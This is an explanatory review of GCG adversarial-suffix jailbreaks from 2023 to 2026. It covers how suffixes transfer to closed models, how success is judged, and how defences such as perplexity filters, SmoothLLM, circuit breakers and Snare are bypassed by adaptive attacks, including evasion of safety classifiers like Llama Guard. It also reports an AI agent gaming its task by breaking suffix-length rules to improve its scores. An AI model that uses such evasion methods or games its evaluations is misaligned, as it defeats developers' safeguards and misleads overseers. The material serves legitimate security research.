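A longer search did not always produce a better transfer attack. During the search on the four source models, the researchers tested intermediate suffixes on closed models. In the first half of the run, the loss on the source models fell steeply and the success rate on the closed models rose. In the second half, the loss fell only slightly further and the success rate dropped, because the search had begun to overfit to Vicuna and Guanaco.

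The paper's table may therefore understate how well its suffixes could transfer, because the team kept the ones with the lowest loss. An attacker also can't tell from the loss on the source models when to stop the search, and testing suffixes on the target takes queries that its owner can see. An attacker could hold one open model out of the search and stop when success on that model peaks, though this works only if the held-out model behaves like the target.

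The choice of source models mattered too. The better Vicuna suffix worked on 2.6% of requests to Claude 1, while the suffix computed on both Vicuna and Guanaco worked on 37.6%. On GPT-4, adding Guanaco lowered the rate from 34.5% to 29.1%. One search on four models is weak evidence, but the 35-point increase on Claude 1 is hard to attribute to chance.

Zou and colleagues suspected that the suffixes worked so well on GPT-3.5 because of distillation, since Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. Earlier work on images had shown that attacks transfer better between a model and its imitation than between models trained independently. If they were right, the GPT-3.5 result overstates how well the attack would transfer to most targets, because few have such an imitation available. They proposed testing this by making similar imitations of Claude and GPT-4 and checking whether attacks on those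 models improved. Researchers took up the question in 2025.

The paper's table only partly supports the distillation explanation. If Vicuna were especially useful for attacking GPT-3.5, suffixes computed on Vicuna alone should have worked much better on GPT-3.5 than on other models. They worked on 34.3% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 34.5% to GPT-4. GPT-3.5 had a higher rate than GPT-4 only when the search included the Guanaco models or when several suffixes were used. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4 comes from the same company and may share much of its training with GPT-3.5. The near-total failure on both Claude models fits the distillation explanation, but the PaLM-2 results fit it less well, even allowing for the eight tries.

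By December 2023 Kolter had moved towards a different explanation, though he called all of his ideas about the cause hypothesis. He said that distillation from ChatGPT could be a factor but did not explain why the attacks worked on other companies' models, and he firmly rejected similar architecture as the cause. He thought the most likely cause was that the models share much of their pretraining data, which is internet text. Ilyas and colleagues had attributed adversarial attacks on images to useful but fragile patterns in the data. Kolter drew on their account to suggest that a string that looks like noise might carry some real meaning for any model trained on enough web text.

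Another result in the paper bears on both explanations. The team computed suffixes on several sets of source models and measured each suffix's average success rate across a group of closed models. Suffixes computed on LLaMA models that had learned from Claude's outputs did best, so Vicuna, though convenient, was not the best source available to an attacker. A simple version of the distillation hypothesis predicts that these suffixes work better on Claude, but it accounts for the higher average only if the gain on Claude was large enough to raise the average by itself. The average alone can't show whether it was.

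Some of the transfer may have happened because the suffixes contained English instructions that might work on any model that reads English. When the search covered several models and requests, the suffixes tended to contain scraps of readable English. One included a garbled instruction to repeat the first sentence with "Sure" in front, which is almost the search's objective in words. Kolter mentioned another scrap that asks the model to write the opposite afterwards, a trick that people had already found by hand. Many of the suffixes had no such structure, though, so this cannot explain all of the transfer.

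### Disclosure, and what the companies did

Metz (2023) reported in the *New York Times* that the researchers had warned Anthropic, Google and OpenAI earlier in the week of publication. The team released its code and data and showed some of the working suffixes, but withheld others to limit misuse.

The authors argued that any determined team would have found the method, and that another kind of jailbreak added little harm for the moment because handwritten ones were already all over the internet. They were more worried about later systems. Matt Fredrikson, one of the authors, told Carnegie Mellon University that the harm from what a chatbot can be prompted to say may not be especially severe, and that the concern was models acting in autonomous systems without human supervision. He also defended research on attacks as a way to develop defences, many of which build directly on the attacks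 they are meant to stop.

Kolter made the same case in his talk. He thought that getting a chatbot to explain how to hotwire a car was a curiosity, but that the same attack was a security hole in a model that handles untrusted material inside a larger system. His example was Llama Guard, an open model Meta had just released that labels conversations as safe or unsafe. On the day of the release, his team ran GCG on it and found a string that made it label anything safe.

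The companies responded politely but gave few details. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic told Metz that the company was looking for ways to thwart such attacks and that "there is more work to be done". Google's spokesman said the company had built important guardrails into Bard and would keep improving them. OpenAI thanked the researchers. It also told Fast Company, for *Computer scientists claim to have discovered ‘unlimited’ ways to jailbreak ChatGPT*, that it was working on "a general and agile way to fix model weaknesses". It did not answer when the magazine asked whether it had already known about this weakness.

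Some of the first reports made the attack sound stronger than it was. Claude 2 had complied with 8 of 388 requests, but Metz wrote that anyone could use the attack to get nearly unlimited harmful information from any of the leading chatbots. The Center for AI Safety, which had helped produce the research, told readers of its *AI Safety Newsletter #17* that the suffixes make any model's safety controls fail.

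The newsletter also blamed Meta, arguing that one open model can endanger many other companies' systems. Bruce Schneier had feared that people would say this. In *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks*, he called it "a terrible argument", like those in old disputes over open-source software, and wrote that what people learn from inspecting open models is essential for hardening closed ones (Schneier, 2023). Both sides based their arguments on the same week-old paper, which demonstrated an attack but no defence.

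On the day of publication, the programmer Simon Willison tried one of the published strings on ChatGPT and found that it still worked, as he reported in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Willison, 2023). The Center for AI Safety wrote soon afterwards that the companies had taken "preliminary measures". But as far as Kolter could tell, they had only blocked the exact string that appeared in the press, probably because so many people were pasting it in. Researchers soon turned to more general filters, and by September *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) had benchmarked several simple defences.

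Kolter's account suggests that the companies did more than ban one string. Anthropic seemed to have protected Claude 2 in some way and then extended the protection to Claude 1. Claude 1 became much harder to attack, though his team could still break it with some work by hand. Around October, the team's attacks stopped working on ChatGPT. It would start to answer, then stop and refuse to continue. Kolter guessed that OpenAI had added a second model to check the answers and later removed it because it got in the way of ordinary users, but he could not confirm this.

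By 9 December the attack was working again. Kolter opened his talk by trying it live on the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, and it worked on the first attempt. He had warned the audience that it succeeded only about half the time and would probably need six attempts.

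## 2024: repeat tests find that suffixes transfer unevenly

Zou and colleagues tried only three suffixes on closed models, too few to show how often a new search produces one that transfers. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, ran 63 searches and tested suffixes on 13 open models. They use "universal" to mean that an attack works on many models, rather than on many requests.

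### Thirteen open models

Meade and colleagues ran GCG with nearly the same settings as in 2023. For the main test, they took three sets of Vicuna and Guanaco source models from the 2023 paper and computed three suffixes on each set. They computed each suffix on 25 AdvBench requests and tested it on the same 25, which should have favoured the attack. They took the requests from a subset of AdvBench without near-duplicates, because 25 of the original requests mention a bomb.

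Their judge was Meta's Llama Guard. They reported how much a suffix raised the success rate:

rise = ASR with the suffix − ASR without it (or zero, if that is negative)

This matters for models that already refuse poorly. Koala, an open chatbot, gave harmful replies to 32% of the AdvBench requests without a suffix, so an ASR of 40% with a suffix would be a rise of only 8 percentage points.

For each set, the average rise across its three suffixes was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-beta. Suffixes from two of the three sets had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat, and the suffixes computed only on Vicuna models had some effect on Guanaco-7B.

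Computing suffixes on the resistant models themselves did not help much. Suffixes computed on Llama2-13B-Chat raised the success rate on that model by an average of 4 points. Suffixes did not transfer between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 in either direction. The 2019 trigger had transferred easily between two sizes of GPT-2, but those models had no refusal training.

Results on Phi-3 Mini, another open model, fall in between. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), suffixes computed on Llama 2 and Vicuna models succeeded against it 25.9% of the time, compared with 53.65% for suffixes computed on Phi-3 Mini itself.

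Meade and colleagues claim that most GCG runs fail to find a good suffix, and that a suffix found using one set of source models fails on most other models. They leave open whether some suffixes transfer to the resistant models. They stopped every search after 24 hours, and by then many searches on the resistant models had found no suffix that worked even on those models, though a longer or better search might have found one.

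### Refusing is not the same as resisting

The Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling models had all been trained with preference optimization, which uses comparisons between answers. The other seven models had been fine-tuned for safety, if at all, only by imitating example conversations.

To compare the two kinds of training more directly, Meade and colleagues fine-tuned three models from the base version of Llama 2 7B. The first was trained to imitate replies from Llama2-7B-Chat, the second on general instructions mixed with 2,000 safety examples, and the third on examples that a model had generated under written guidelines. Across five sets of unsafe requests, the three models gave harmful replies 0.2%, 2.1% and 4.8% of the time, respectively, compared with 1.0% for Starling-7B-beta. On plain requests, the first model was about as safe as Llama2-7B-Chat.

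GCG broke all three models within the first few steps of a search, but searches on Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-beta were slow and often failed. So a model can refuse nearly every plain request and still have almost no resistance to a suffix. On several fine-tuned models, a suffix that worked on the 25 requests it was optimized on also worked on very different ones, such as requests for hate speech.

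The type of training cannot fully explain why suffixes transfer unevenly. The transferred suffixes also failed on OpenChat-3.5-7B, which had no preference optimization for safety, but worked on GPT-3.5, which had preference optimization. The amount of training may matter as much as the type, since Meta put far more safety training into Llama 2 Chat than the small fine-tuned models received. But the Tulu 3 results show that more training does not always help.

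### Why both sets of results can be right

Meade and colleagues write that their results do not contradict those from 2023. When they repeated part of the original experiment with the same requests and judge, they got similar success rates on four open models. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, though the results they cite come from a judge that only checks for refusal phrases. They saw little transfer to GPT-4.

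Part of the difference comes from the targets, because the new test included open models with preference optimization for safety, and the 2023 paper had not tried to transfer its suffixes to such models. Another part comes from reporting an average instead of the best result, which can differ widely because success varies between runs. In a check on Llama2-7B-Chat, three suffixes computed directly on that model worked on an average of 38% of 100 new requests, and the best of the three worked on 59.7%. Zou and colleagues had reported 84% for a single suffix in the equivalent test.

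Results on closed models are harder to compare because their developers may have changed them since 2023, as Kolter suspected OpenAI had done with ChatGPT. Meade and colleagues say little about these models for that reason, and because outsiders cannot tell which filters or hidden instructions are used with them. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found that two versions of GCG worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on GPT-4o or Llama-3.1 70B. They suspected that developers had trained the newer models on such suffixes.

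However, patching cannot explain the failures on Llama 2. Zou and colleagues attacked that model in the paper that introduced GCG, so Meta had finished training it before the method was public. Nobody can add a filter to weights that a researcher runs on their own machine, either.

### The best of fifty suffixes

Huang, Shah and colleagues based a reply on this variation between runs. Their 2024 workshop paper, *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, reported that a suffix computed on one model and one request can already be universal and transferable. The 2025 conference version, *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, gives fuller numbers. The judge was Llama Guard 2, the successor to the one used in the April study, so the choice of judge explains little of the two teams' disagreement.

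Huang and colleagues ran GCG separately on each of 50 AdvBench requests for each of five open models, then tried every suffix on all 50 requests. On Llama 2, the suffixes worked on 34% of the requests they were computed for, but the best single suffix worked on 88% of the 50 requests. On Llama 3, the figures were 2% and 18%.

If GCG found the best possible suffix for each request, no shared suffix could outperform those made for individual requests. The 2023 paper also reported a shared suffix that did so on Llama 2. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to luck, because repeating the search with ten different random seeds produced suffixes of very different strength. Some starting requests also yielded better suffixes than others, even after accounting for luck. Huang and colleagues further suspect that the usual search target, a response that opens by agreeing to the request, is a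 poor one.

By their count, fewer than 10% of the suffixes were strong. If one search in ten produces a strong suffix, three searches have only a 27% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.9³), and averaging the three results then dilutes its effect. The April study's suffixes were not quite comparable, since each came from a search over 25 requests, but a test with three suffixes per set could similarly miss what a test with 50 finds.

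Other teams also found strong suffixes to be rare. For *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), researchers computed 100 suffixes, each for one request, and found one that worked broadly on a small Qwen model. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) reports results for more than 1,000 such suffixes on Gemma 2. Most worked on over 2% of requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. In *Augmented Adversarial Trigger Learning* (2025), Wang and Qi changed the search's objective and also got suffixes computed for a single request to work on others.

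An attacker still has to find out which suffix is the strong one. The percentages below are success rates for ordinary GCG suffixes computed on Llama 3 and tried on OpenAI's models.

| How the suffix was chosen | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each suffix on its own request | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| The suffix that did best on the target, same 50 requests | 50 | 10 | 2 |
| One suffix chosen on those requests, 50 new requests | 20 | 2 | 2 |
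| Any of the 50 suffixes, 50 new requests | 70 | 2 | 2 |

Finding the best suffix for a target this way means testing 50 suffixes on 50 requests each, and those 2,500 queries give up much of the secrecy of a transfer attack. The third row is closer to what an attacker could expect from a single suffix prepared in advance. On GPT-4o, the choice of suffix hardly matters because almost nothing worked, and 2% of 50 requests is one reply.

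The source model made a large difference. The best suffix from an early Mistral model worked on 92% of requests to GPT-3.5, compared with 54% for the best one from Vicuna, although Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs. No suffix from any of the five source models worked on more than 2% of requests to GPT-4 or more than 6% of requests to GPT-4o.

The reply's results on the Llama models do support the April study. Huang and colleagues tried 200 suffixes from the other four models on Llama 2, and none worked on more than 4% of requests. On Llama 3, the highest rate was 2%. Rarity does not convincingly explain these failures.

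The IRIS method changed the suffix search to improve transfer. It builds on earlier research that compared a model's average internal activations on harmful and harmless requests. The difference between the two averages gives a "refusal direction", and a model tends to refuse when a prompt pushes its activations that way. IRIS looks for a suffix that makes compliance likely and also keeps the activations away from this direction. Suffixes that GCG computed on Llama 3 with this goal worked on 86% of new requests to GPT-3.5, 30% to GPT-4 and 22% to GPT-4o. A later analysis, *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), found that the push away from the refusal direction was the property of a suffix most strongly linked to transfer.

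IRIS had its highest success rates, 76% on GPT-4o and 52% on GPT-4, when combined with AutoDAN, a search that starts from a handwritten jailbreak. AutoDAN alone reached 56% on GPT-4o and 14% on GPT-4. These results show that text developed on an open model can work on a closed one, but they are poor evidence on whether computed gibberish transfers, because a person wrote the starting text.

### What a judge counts as success

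Huang and colleagues regard their success rates as lower bounds because Llama Guard 2 often missed harmful replies in foreign languages and harmful fake news. But Llama Guard 2 only classifies replies as safe or unsafe, so a reply can count as a success even if it is useless to the person who asked. Meade and colleagues did not check for usefulness either, and they cut replies off after 64 tokens, which is only enough for the start of a full answer.

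Many jailbreak papers use a cruder automatic check, which searches the reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry", "As an AI" or "illegal" and counts a success if it finds none. Meade and colleagues took a check of this kind from the work of Zou and colleagues, who had defined success as a reasonable attempt at the request. The check can miss a success when a model complies but adds that the act is illegal. More often, it counts a failure as a success. In one example from the April study, Starling-7B-beta was given a request for instructions on stealing from a store, plus a suffix, and began a guide to avoiding theft. The first tip was to write a shopping list and stick to it. The quoted part of the reply contains no refusal phrase.

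GCG's measured success rate can depend heavily on how replies are judged. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran GCG directly on Vicuna-7B and scored its replies to 50 requests. Phrase matching gave a success rate of 90%, while a Qwen model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was gave 34%. With no attack, the rates were 30% and 24%, so the suffixes added 60 points under phrase matching but only 10 under the Qwen judge. Across eight attacks and three open models, success rates averaged 68.3% with phrase matching and 26.8% with the Qwen judge. Nobody had checked the Qwen model's accuracy on this task against human ratings, so its figures can't be taken as the true rates either. Phrase matching also doesn't always give the higher rate. On Vicuna, it gave 92% for an attack based on persuasion, while the Qwen judge gave 100%.

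Souly and colleagues had designed the scoring instructions that this judge followed. Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 requests that major developers forbid and that have checkable answers. A language model decides whether a reply refuses, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, with each rating rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores zero whatever else the reply contains, and so does a reply that is willing but neither specific nor convincing.

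To test the scores, the team paid five people to rate replies to 17 kinds of jailbreak and used the median rating for each of 1,361 replies. Phrase matching overstated success by an average of 0.484 on the 0-to-1 scale, and StrongREJECT by 0.012. On GPT-3.5, phrase matching also ranked the jailbreaks partly in reverse. Its correlation with the human ranking was −0.394, compared with 0.846 for StrongREJECT. HarmBench, another judge from the same year, did nearly as well as StrongREJECT, so the problem was with the older judges. The 17 jailbreaks included many handwritten templates and translations, so it would be a mistake to subtract 0.484 from a published result for GCG.

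Some ways of judging replies can greatly overstate how well translating requests works as an attack. An earlier paper reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked 43% of the time on GPT-4. Souly and colleagues repeated its example, a request for instructions for an explosive, and found that the full replies were too vague to use. When Nguyen and colleagues tested translation into four rarely used languages, phrase matching scored its success rate at 96.0% and the Qwen judge at 2.7%. In 31 of 50 selected replies, Vicuna only translated the request back into English.

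### Whether the answers are any good

Souly and colleagues suspected that many jailbreaks make the model perform worse. They tried 37 of them on Dolphin, a model without safety training. Dolphin has no refusals for a jailbreak to overcome, so any change in the score must come from the quality of the answer. They also tested the jailbreaks on GPT-4o with 171 harmless exam questions. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at stopping refusals tended to lower the quality of the answers most.

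Few researchers can tell whether instructions for a weapon would work, and a language model acting as judge may not know either. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem by making models refuse questions with known answers. They told or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse school mathematics or multiple-choice biology, jailbroke them, and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's original accuracy that the attack costs, counting only questions the jailbroken model answers:

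tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / original accuracy

PAIR, a method in which a second model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies, caused the largest drop in accuracy. The 70-billion-parameter Llama normally got 93.9% of the school mathematics problems right, but only roughly 8% after PAIR, a relative drop of about 92%. A larger version of Llama did no better overall. Fine-tuning the refusals away left accuracy largely intact, so the refusal training did not cause the drop.

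An attack's success rate did not clearly predict its tax. On the school mathematics problems, GCG and TAP, a relative of PAIR, got past refusals about equally often, but TAP had one of the highest taxes and GCG's was much lower. This is likely in part because GCG's suffix leaves the wording of the question unchanged, while PAIR and TAP rewrite the text around the question and may change how the model interprets it.

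To test a closed model, Nikolić and colleagues reworded mathematics problems so that they seemed to be about bombs or drugs, which made Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse most of them. PAIR and TAP got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26% compared with problems reworded to be about subjects such as unicorns. They ran GCG only on the Llama models for which they had computed the suffixes, so their results do not show how much a transferred suffix reduces accuracy.

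## 2023 to 2026: defences developed on open models and how they held up

The first defences against GCG relied on its suffixes looking like gibberish. Researchers could test these defences on the same open models that the attack had used, and later researchers could attack the defences on those models too.

### Perplexity filters

A language model's token probabilities also show how strange a text is. The surprise of a token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average surprise:

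perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity filter rejects any prompt that scores above a threshold. In an invented example, a request of 30 ordinary tokens has an average surprise of 3, a perplexity of about 20, and the 20-token suffix after it has an average of 8, a perplexity of about 2,980. The average over the whole prompt is (30 × 3 + 20 × 8) / 50 = 5, which gives a perplexity of only about 148. Padding the prompt with 200 more ordinary tokens lowers the average to 3.4 and the perplexity to about 30. A better filter scores short windows of text and rejects the prompt if any window scores too high, since padding cannot lower the average in a window that contains only suffix.

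*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* tested two perplexity filters on five open models. One scored the whole prompt and the other scored it in ten-token windows. The researchers set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain AdvBench request, so that the filters would flag adversarial suffixes and leave plain harmful requests for the model to refuse. The whole-prompt filter missed 1% of the GCG prompts on one model and none on the others, while the windowed filter caught them all.

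On average, the whole-prompt filter also rejected 6.3% of harmless prompts, and the windowed filter rejected 8.9%. The windowed filter's rate rose to 16% when Guanaco computed the probabilities. These rates are too high for a commercial service, and the researchers suggested passing flagged prompts to a second check instead of rejecting them. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of attacks and defences, cites another team that found a high rate of false alarms when perplexity was the only signal.

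The researchers then attacked their own filter by adding perplexity to the quantity that GCG tries to lower:

L = (1 − α) · L_opening + α · L_perplexity

The first term is the usual loss for getting the model to open its reply agreeably, and α sets how much weight the search gives to making the text look normal. With α at 0.1, almost every suffix passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one, and the suffixes became much less effective as jailbreaks. Ten-token suffixes were the best compromise. They worked on 52% of requests and passed the windowed filter 32% of the time, so about 17% would both work and pass if the two outcomes were independent. The researchers concluded that GCG could not easily satisfy both goals, but they left open whether a better search could.

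In March 2024, *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* reported a more successful attack. Its test is simple: the defence only has to stop a model from writing the word "purple". A perplexity filter separated ordinary GCG suffixes from natural prompts perfectly, but the researchers then computed suffixes with the filter in mind, and these had a perplexity well below that of natural prompts. Getting a model to write one word is easier than getting a full harmful answer, so this doesn't overturn the 2023 result. It does show that a defence can detect every existing suffix and still miss new ones computed to evade it. A protective system prompt (hidden instructions from the developer) had the same weakness. It protected Llama 2 Chat from 86.3% of suffixes computed without it, but from almost none of those computed with it in place.

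### SmoothLLM

Changing a few characters often stops a GCG suffix from working, whereas an ordinary request still works with a few typos. Alexander Robey and colleagues used this difference in SmoothLLM, a defence they published in October 2023. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes characters in each, runs the model on every copy and returns an answer that agrees with the majority. According to *Against The Achilles' Heel*, SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate to below 1%.

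The majority vote amplifies differences in how often attacks survive the alterations. If a suffix still works in 20% of the altered copies, the chance that it works in a majority of nine copies, at least five, is about 2%. For a fluent jailbreak that still works in 80% of copies, the chance is 98%.

*Snare* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested both defences on three open models, using 100 harmful requests and GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows attack success rates in per cent for GCG and for AutoDAN, which produces readable text.

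| Model and attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GCG | 28 | 4 | 10 |
| Llama 3 8B, GCG | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Vicuna 13B, GCG | 71 | 9 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, AutoDAN | 61 | 61 | 60 |
| Llama 3 8B, AutoDAN | 29 | 29 | 7 |
| Vicuna 13B, AutoDAN | 49 | 49 | 46 |

The filter made no difference to AutoDAN, and SmoothLLM helped substantially only on Llama 3. SmoothLLM also added 39 seconds on average because the model has to process many copies of each prompt. Both defences still have some use against transfer attacks. An attacker who cannot see which filter a closed product uses may not know that the suffix needs to be fluent. But fluent attacks were public by the end of 2023, and an attacker can start with one.

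### Training the model itself

Adversarial training trains a model on attacks so that it learns to refuse despite them. It is widely regarded as the strongest defence for image classifiers, where it is practical because an attack takes as few as one to five gradient computations. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* estimates that a GCG attack takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than an image attack, which is too much to compute new suffixes at every training step.

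In HarmBench (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, Mantas Mazeika, Long Phan and colleagues reduced the compute needed for adversarial training with a method called R2D2. It keeps a pool of suffixes and updates some of them with a few GCG steps as training goes on, so the attacks adapt as the model changes. They applied it to Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and GCG then succeeded much less often on it than on Llama 2 Chat. PAIR and TAP, which rewrite requests in readable language, still often succeeded. In April 2024, Maksym Andriushchenko, Francesco Croce and Nicolas Flammarion reported success rates of nearly 100% on several models, including the Zephyr model trained with R2D2. They combined a handwritten template, adapted to each target, with a random search that needs no gradients.

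Some of the team behind GCG, including Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson, helped develop circuit breakers, a defence from June 2024 that changes a model's internal activations. The researchers recorded the original model's activations on harmful text, then fine-tuned the model with a penalty for activations that pointed in a similar direction on the same text. A second penalty kept activations on ordinary conversations close to what they had been. If a suffix gets the model to start a harmful answer, its activations should move away from the recorded ones and the answer should turn into nonsense, even if the model doesn't recognise the attack.

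Circuit breakers worked very well against transferred suffixes. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) trained them into two open models and tested those models on suffixes computed on other models. None of the suffixes worked on Llama 3 and 1% worked on Mistral, compared with about 36% on Mistral without a defence.

But circuit breakers also made models respond to some harmless requests with nonsense. When Wertheizer and colleagues sent harmless questions that sound risky, the protected Llama 3 garbled 77% of its answers and the protected Mistral 22%. Llama 3's score on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, fell by only 1.6 points, so a developer who checked nothing else would probably have missed the damage. These results should be treated with caution because the researchers were promoting a rival defence and had retrained the circuit breakers themselves. However, the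 public version of the protected Mistral garbled 83% of its answers.

### Adaptive attacks on twelve published defences

In October 2025, fourteen researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere argued that most defences had been tested only against old jailbreaks or generic methods such as GCG, with no changes to suit the defence (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). They took 12 published defences, chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each one, and adapted it to that defence.

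They used four kinds of attack. One followed gradients. A second used reinforcement learning, in which a language model proposes attacks and its weights change according to how well they score. The third was an evolutionary search, with a language model rewriting the more promising attempts. The last was a competition with more than 500 human participants. The best automated attacks did as follows:

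| Type of defence | Defence | Adaptive success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Changes to the model's training | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | every case tested |
| | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check for hijacking | Data Sentinel | every case tested |
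| | MELON | 95% |

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Meta SecAlign, for example, is an open model that Meta trained to ignore instructions hidden in the material it reads, and the standard attacks in one benchmark had worked on it 2% of the time. MELON runs an AI agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions, since only hidden instructions could be causing them. The search beat MELON 76% of the time without being tailored to it, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how MELON worked. These rates can't be used to rank the defences, because each defence was tested on the benchmark from its own paper or a similar one.

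The choice of attack matters as much as the totals in the debate about open weights. Nasr and colleagues call gradient methods for text "still unreliable" and generally recommend the other three, none of which needs a target's weights. The attackers did need many attempts and good feedback. When they attacked filters, they could see each filter's confidence score as well as its decision. One of those filters, Google's Model Armor, is a closed product. Still, someone who downloads a defence can make unlimited attempts with perfect feedback and without any company noticing.

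People were better attackers than the software. On a selection of the tasks, the evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants, taken together, succeeded on every one. (That compares hundreds of people with one program, so it doesn't show that a typical person would win.)

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. In their view, a defence that falls to a cluster of graphics processors in 24 hours offers no real security. *Baseline Defenses* had argued nearly the opposite in 2023. It held that realistic attackers have limited computing power, so a defence that greatly increases the computation an attack needs is worth having. Each position makes sense for a different threat. A company worried about a state-backed weapons programme should assume an attacker with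 a cluster of that size, but a filter is still useful against people who paste attack strings from the internet. Nasr and colleagues accept this and call filters useful but limited.

Their results also fit how R2D2 had performed. They write that in work on images, adversarial training has given meaningful protection only when researchers compute the attacks during training, and then only against the kind of attack they used. R2D2's training did compute attacks this way, using GCG, and the protection it gave was mostly against GCG.

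### Search methods designed by AI agents

Adaptive attacks used to take a skilled person's time. *Claudini* (2026) used AI agents for much of this work. The main agent, Claude Opus 4.6, had a library of 33 published search methods, their results, and a program for testing new ones within a fixed computing budget. It repeatedly proposed a method, wrote the code, ran it, and used the result to plan the next attempt.

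The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that reads a message and a safety policy and decides whether the message breaks the policy. An attack succeeded if the model classified a harmful message as safe. The agent developed its methods on a single request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The best earlier method succeeded on 47.5% of those 40. In two separate runs of about 100 experiments each, the agent's best methods succeeded on 75% and 80%.

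In the other test, the agent had to make three small open models produce sequences of random tokens, a task with few shortcuts where success depends on good search. The researchers then used the resulting methods to try to make Meta SecAlign print a particular word. On the 70-billion-parameter version, they succeeded in all 50 tests, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after careful tuning. On the 8-billion version, the best rate was 92%.

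The search method carried over from one model to another, but the program still had to compute each suffix on the model under attack, from that model's weights, so these were not transfer attacks in the usual sense. *Claudini* does not report how often the suffixes would work on ChatGPT or Claude, and it cites the need for white-box access as one reason to expect little serious misuse.

The agents mostly recombined and tuned published ideas. Without the library, Opus 4.6 did far worse, ending with a loss of 2.12 on the random-token task instead of 0.12. The new ideas were mostly ways to restart a stuck search. The agents also cheated. After running out of real improvements, Opus 4.6 used longer suffixes than the rules allowed and searched for random starting points that happened to score well. This improved its scores in training but didn't help on new requests.

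Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, did about as well as Opus 4.6 on the random-token task, so an attacker may not need a closed model even to run the research. Defenders can use the same tools, because *Claudini*'s code is public. The paper recommends making this kind of automated attack the minimum test for any new defence.

### Two defences from 2026

Du and colleagues designed Snare to interfere with the attacker's search for a suffix, whereas most filters try to recognise a suffix after someone has found it. Snare fine-tunes a model so that searches tend to drift towards 100 "trap tokens", chosen because they almost never occur in normal text. The attacker then either gets stuck with a suffix that doesn't work or finds one that contains a trap token, which the defender can detect.

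The training has four parts:

- A suffix containing a trap token should have a slightly lower attack loss than the same suffix without it, so that the search prefers it.
- The gradient should rank a trap token above all ordinary tokens as a replacement.
- The loss for a suffix with a trap token should nevertheless stay above 2, which keeps the probability of the agreeable opening below about 13.5%.
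- The model should answer such a suffix with something harmless that doesn't look like a refusal. An attack that treats the absence of a refusal as success will then stop too early.

The last part worked particularly well against AutoDAN. All of AutoDAN's reported successes were false on two of the three models, and 96% were false on Vicuna.

Du and colleagues report that their defence, Snare, cut the average success rate of five attacks from 53% to 1%. The 1% leaves out jailbreaks that worked but contained a trap token. With those included, attackers succeeded in 124 of 1,500 attempts, or 8.27%. Snare traced 109 of the 124, including all 91 from one attack designed to transfer well, but only 18 of the 33 from the other four attacks. Tracing is also useful only if somebody acts on it, for example by blocking the answer. Because a single trap token is enough to flag a prompt, Snare wrongly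 flagged 0.23% of harmless texts for Qwen and Llama and about 5% for Vicuna.

One of the team's adaptive attackers knew and avoided every trap token. It ran GCG for up to 4,000 steps, eight times the usual number, and never succeeded. This is better than many defences managed in 2023, but these adaptive tests used only GCG on one Qwen model, where GCG had worked just 28% of the time to begin with. The team also tried handwritten jailbreaks and PAIR, whose average success rates fell to 4% and 6% respectively. None of these attackers adapted to Snare with the methods Nasr and colleagues used, which were reinforcement learning and human competitors.

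Snare does less to protect other models. Du and colleagues computed suffixes on protected and unprotected versions of three open models and sent them to Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini. With Llama 3 as the source, protection lowered the average success rate from 15% to about 11%. The rate stayed at 10.3% with Qwen and rose from 2% to 3.7% with Vicuna. An attacker can also use the unprotected version of a model as the source, since it remains available for download.

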